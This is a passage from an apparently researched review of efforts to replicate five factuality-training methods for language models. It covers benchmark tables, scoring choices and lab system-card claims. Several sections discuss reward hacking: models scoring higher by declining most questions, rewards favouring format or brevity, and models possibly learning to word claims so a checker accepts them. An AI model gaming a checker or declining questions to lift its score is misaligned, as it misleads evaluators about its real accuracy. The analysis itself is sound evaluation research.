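| FLAME, biographies (FActScore) | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, Alpaca Fact (FActScore) | +7.1 | +2.5 |
| FLAME, FAVA (FActScore) | +6.0 | −0.6 |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3 model (F1@100) | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, Gemma-2B without general data (F1@100) | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO, biographies (precision) | +21.2 | +1.1 |
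| FactGRPO, Alpaca Fact (precision) | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, effect of PPO (accuracy on known questions) | +1.2 | +0.3 |

KnowRL's published score also rose again, but only because its released model declined most questions.

The FLAME rerun used the original 70-billion-parameter model and took 547 of the 627 GPU hours that the team spent repeating the original experiments. The results suggest that FLAME's changes to DPO replicated better than its changes to SFT. Before any preference training, changing the SFT data raised the biography score by 4.8 points in the original but only 0.7 in the rerun. The DPO changes did at least as well as before. Standard DPO lowered the score by 2.3 points in the rerun and FLAME's DPO lowered it by only 0.4, compared with 2.4 and 1.6 in the original.

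One possible reason is that standard SFT did less damage this time, leaving less for FLAME to repair. The model scored 53.9 after SFT, compared with 44.7 in the original study. That difference is larger than any gain from FLAME, and some of it may come from the scoring rather than the model.

The loss of helpfulness also began in SFT. FLAME's SFT model won 19.3% of comparisons and the standard one won 26.1%, whereas FLAME's was slightly ahead in the original study. The rerun's SFT data for FLAME lacked the 1,630 examples of scoring answers that the original recipe included. Amatya and colleagues also had to substitute other reward models, because the originals were never released, and replace the retired GPT-4 judge. They say they can't tell which of these differences caused the gap.

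FactAlign's released Llama-3 model gave the most convincing replication of the five. On 190 questions, its precision rose 5.5 points, from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published gain of 6.6 points. It made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. The gain in F1@100 was smaller than the published one, but the test questions were new, and both models wrote only about 46 claims per answer instead of more than 120.

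This result also shows how much the scoring procedure matters. When the team evaluated one model twice on 64 questions, the scores differed by 1.5 points, with an uncertainty of several points either way, so a gain of 2.7 points between separate evaluations could easily be noise. Scoring both models in the same session, question by question, narrowed the 95% interval for the gain to 1.3–4.2 points.

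The retraining of Gemma-2B is much less informative because it left out UltraFeedback. Huang and Chen had already found that FactAlign doesn't improve this model without that dataset, so the failure confirms their published ablation but doesn't test the full method.

The rerun of **FactGRPO** used 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and updated a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one, and it did. The average reward rose from 0.704 in the first fifth of training to 0.718 in the last fifth, a tiny change compared with the variation between batches.

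But short training doesn't explain everything. In the original, SFT raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% before any reinforcement learning. In the rerun, SFT on the same 3,000 released examples left precision unchanged, at about 35% on biographies and 62% on Alpaca Fact. That difference must come from something other than the number of reinforcement learning steps, perhaps how the team fine-tuned or prompted the model.

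In repeating FAITH, the team left out the revision step and used 10,000 of the 93,904 training questions for PPO. Accuracy on known questions rose on SciQ and WebQuestions, barely changed on NQ-Open and fell on TriviaQA. As one would expect from the formula above, the model almost never declined to answer, even though the state predictor had marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each set as unknown. The predictions were useful, since the model was right more than twice as often on questions marked as known than on those marked as unknown.

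Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of publication. They supplied the missing data for the revision step and confirmed that they had lost the step's configuration for Llama-3.

### Five methods on one model

The five original papers share no common base model or test set, so their gains can't be compared directly. Amatya and colleagues therefore applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same four tests. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones:

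| Training | SimpleQA: right | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: supported / all claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
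| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the improvements in this table is statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25. Both losses persisted when an open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced GPT-4o as the judge, although changing the judge altered up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. KnowRL's drop in precision on biographies is also significant.

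FAITH's precision on biographies is high only because its answers are about three words long. The untrained model wrote 274 words on average. SFT on short reference answers cut the average to three, and PPO did not change it. On Alpaca Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claim, and the team scored those as zero. Excluding those answers raises its precision from 10% to 78%.

Amatya and colleagues consider this a fair test because FAITH is presented as a general method for factuality. However, Dong and colleagues define their problem as giving short answers to factual questions, and they trained and tested only on that. The result is a good reason not to use FAITH for biographies, but it provides little evidence about whether the method works as designed.

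FactGRPO's poor result on TruthfulQA may have a similar explanation, since its training used only questions that call for long answers. The trained model put its reasoning and answer in the required format in 83% of biographies but in fewer than 1% of TruthfulQA responses. It also declined to answer 37% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

### Little difference between offline and online training

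FLAME and FactAlign use offline training, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use online training. Neither group did clearly better than the untrained model, and the team concludes that whether training is offline or online matters less than the reward.

Almost all of the change in the models' scores had already happened by the end of SFT, halfway through training. FactGRPO scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA after SFT and 23.1% after reinforcement learning, while FAITH went from 16.5% to 17.0%. KnowRL's precision on biographies was 27.0% after SFT and 28.1% at the end. For the methods with a separate SFT stage, the later training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points, and none of these differences was significant.

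The experiment therefore compares two kinds of training that both had almost no effect. It also does not test helpfulness, where Chen and colleagues found the main advantage of online over offline training. Their study also found online and offline training nearly equal on precision.

### Scoring every model with every reward

If a reward measures factuality, it should give higher scores to more factual models, whichever method produced them. Amatya and colleagues checked this by scoring each model's answers with the rewards from all five methods, leaving out FAITH's very short answers.

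Only two of the rewards gave the model trained on them a significantly higher score than the untrained model. The margin was small for FactAlign's reward and wide for FactGRPO's, but the latter was wide only because every other model failed FactGRPO's format check and received −1. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model higher than the FLAME model. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored FLAME's answers higher than the untrained model's, but none of the four tests supported that ranking.

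The team concludes that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality, and there is good evidence for part of this. The format penalty dominates FactGRPO's score for models that never learned the format. Most of KnowRL's reward stops working on open questions because its fact checker looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and open questions don't supply one.

But the scores can't fully separate a bad reward from weak training. Reward hacking requires the reward to go up, and FactGRPO's barely did. The most direct explanation is that training didn't optimise the reward very far. Some of the comparisons also divide the reward by the number of words, which none of the original methods did in training.

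The same caution applies to filler claims. For each method that wrote long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies (36% to 46%) contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant. FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. This run doesn't appear to have taught the model to write more filler, though longer training might have.

### How scoring choices change the ranking

VeriScore gives credit for filler, so the team also used a language model to remove irrelevant claims from the count of supported ones. This lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact, far more than any method had raised it. (The human audit suggests that the filter removes too much, so these figures are upper limits.)

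The filter also changed the models' ranking. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca Fact before filtering, but afterwards it tied with KnowRL for the lowest among the models that wrote long answers. On biographies, FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to slightly above it.

After filtering, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. Apart from FAITH's very short answers, this was the only significant gain in the comparison. It also depends on $K$, which the team had set to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of models. Adding the final FactGRPO run to the pool would have raised the median to 23, and the gain is no longer significant at that value.

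When $K$ is the median from the models being tested, each model's score depends on which others are in the pool. In one version, five of the twelve models were variants of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered $K$ to 5. FAITH's F1@K was 0.16 at that value, compared with 0.03 at $K = 29$. FactGRPO scored between 0.016 and 0.032 higher than the untrained model at every $K$ the team tried, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on $K$.

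### Which findings survive the study's limits

In the common test, Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small adapters and often for fewer steps than in the original work. A different random seed might have changed the small differences between models, and the study can't show by how much.

The shared starting point also creates problems. FLAME's SFT relies on the model learning from its own answers, but the common test reused targets from the earlier rerun, which Llama-2 70B had generated. The common version therefore lacked the feature that was supposed to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

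Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a harder baseline for some methods than the ones in their original tests, because it has already been through Meta's own alignment training. FLAME was designed to replace such training, and its published gains are over a model given the standard version. Failing to improve a finished chat model doesn't contradict those gains, but it does make the method less useful to anyone who starts from one.

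The findings that don't depend on the amount of training are the most secure. The team tested the released KnowRL and FactAlign models directly, and found that KnowRL's scored higher but gave fewer correct answers, while FactAlign's showed a real gain. The effects of relevance filtering, $K$ and the source of evidence come from scoring the same answers in different ways, so longer training would not remove them. FAITH gives short answers because of the data it learns to imitate.

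FLAME's gain on biographies is less secure because only one rerun supports it, and that rerun used some substitute components. However, the rerun was at full scale and also found an improvement. FLAME's win rate was not reproduced, which at least shows that the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness is fragile.

The study used only a tenth of the training, so it doesn't show that FactGRPO fails. In *Only Say What You Know*, a VeriScore reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K by 6.5 points. This is some evidence in FactGRPO's favor, but it doesn't confirm the original 23-point gain in precision, and nobody has yet repeated the full experiment.

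### Testing with the checker that supplied the reward

Three of the five methods were trained and tested with nearly the same kind of checker. FLAME measured factual precision against Wikipedia, FactAlign used SAFE, and FactGRPO used VeriScore. Some of the published gains could therefore come from the models learning to satisfy the checker.

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's claims is true, and that the checker accepts a share $a$ of the true claims and a share $f$ of the false ones. The measured precision is then

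$$m = a\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If training changes only $p$, the measured gain is $(a-f)$ times the real one, so an imperfect checker makes the method look worse than it is. With $a = 0.75$ and $f = 0.05$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises $m$ from 0.40 to 0.47. But $m$ also reaches 0.47 if $p$ stays at 0.5 and $a$ rises to 0.89, which could happen if the model learned to word its true claims so that a search finds support for them more easily. We can't tell from the checker's score alone which of these happened.

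So far there is little sign that the second effect is large. FactAlign's training labels came from claims checked against Wikipedia. When Amatya and colleagues tested its released model, it gained 2.7 points with web search as evidence and 3.1 with Wikipedia, a difference well within the margin of error. If the model had mainly learned to match Wikipedia, the Wikipedia gain should have been larger by a wider margin. Human raters also confirmed large gains in some of the earliest work, including FactTune.

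A second checker of the same design may still have the same blind spots as the first. Both versions of VeriScore used for FactGRPO, for example, had a blind spot for filler claims. Using a different source of evidence wouldn't change that.

KnowRL has a related problem, although its tests used reference answers, because its reward and its published accuracy both favoured declining.

### What the large laboratories report

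OpenAI and Anthropic both report fewer factual errors in their 2026 models, but their publications don't show whether factuality rewards are the reason.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose cases where models tend to hallucinate.

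That choice also gives a new model some advantage. The test includes these conversations because earlier models made errors in them, so a new model with different weaknesses would probably make fewer of those errors even if it were no more accurate overall.

OpenAI says in the card's section on training that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason and to recognise their mistakes. Neither that section nor the one on hallucinations mentions a reward for factual accuracy. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, published later that month, OpenAI says it trained these cheaper models with similar methods to bring over Astra's advances, including in factuality.

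The hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra changed several times in two days. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the first version gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they were back to the original ones. Astra's rate was about 66% lower than Sol's in the first pair of figures and about 79% lower in the second.

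OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run, which is large compared with a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much of the change is noise.

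Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Its system card that April had separate tests for factual hallucinations, factual hallucinations in multiple languages, false premises in the user's question, and input hallucinations.
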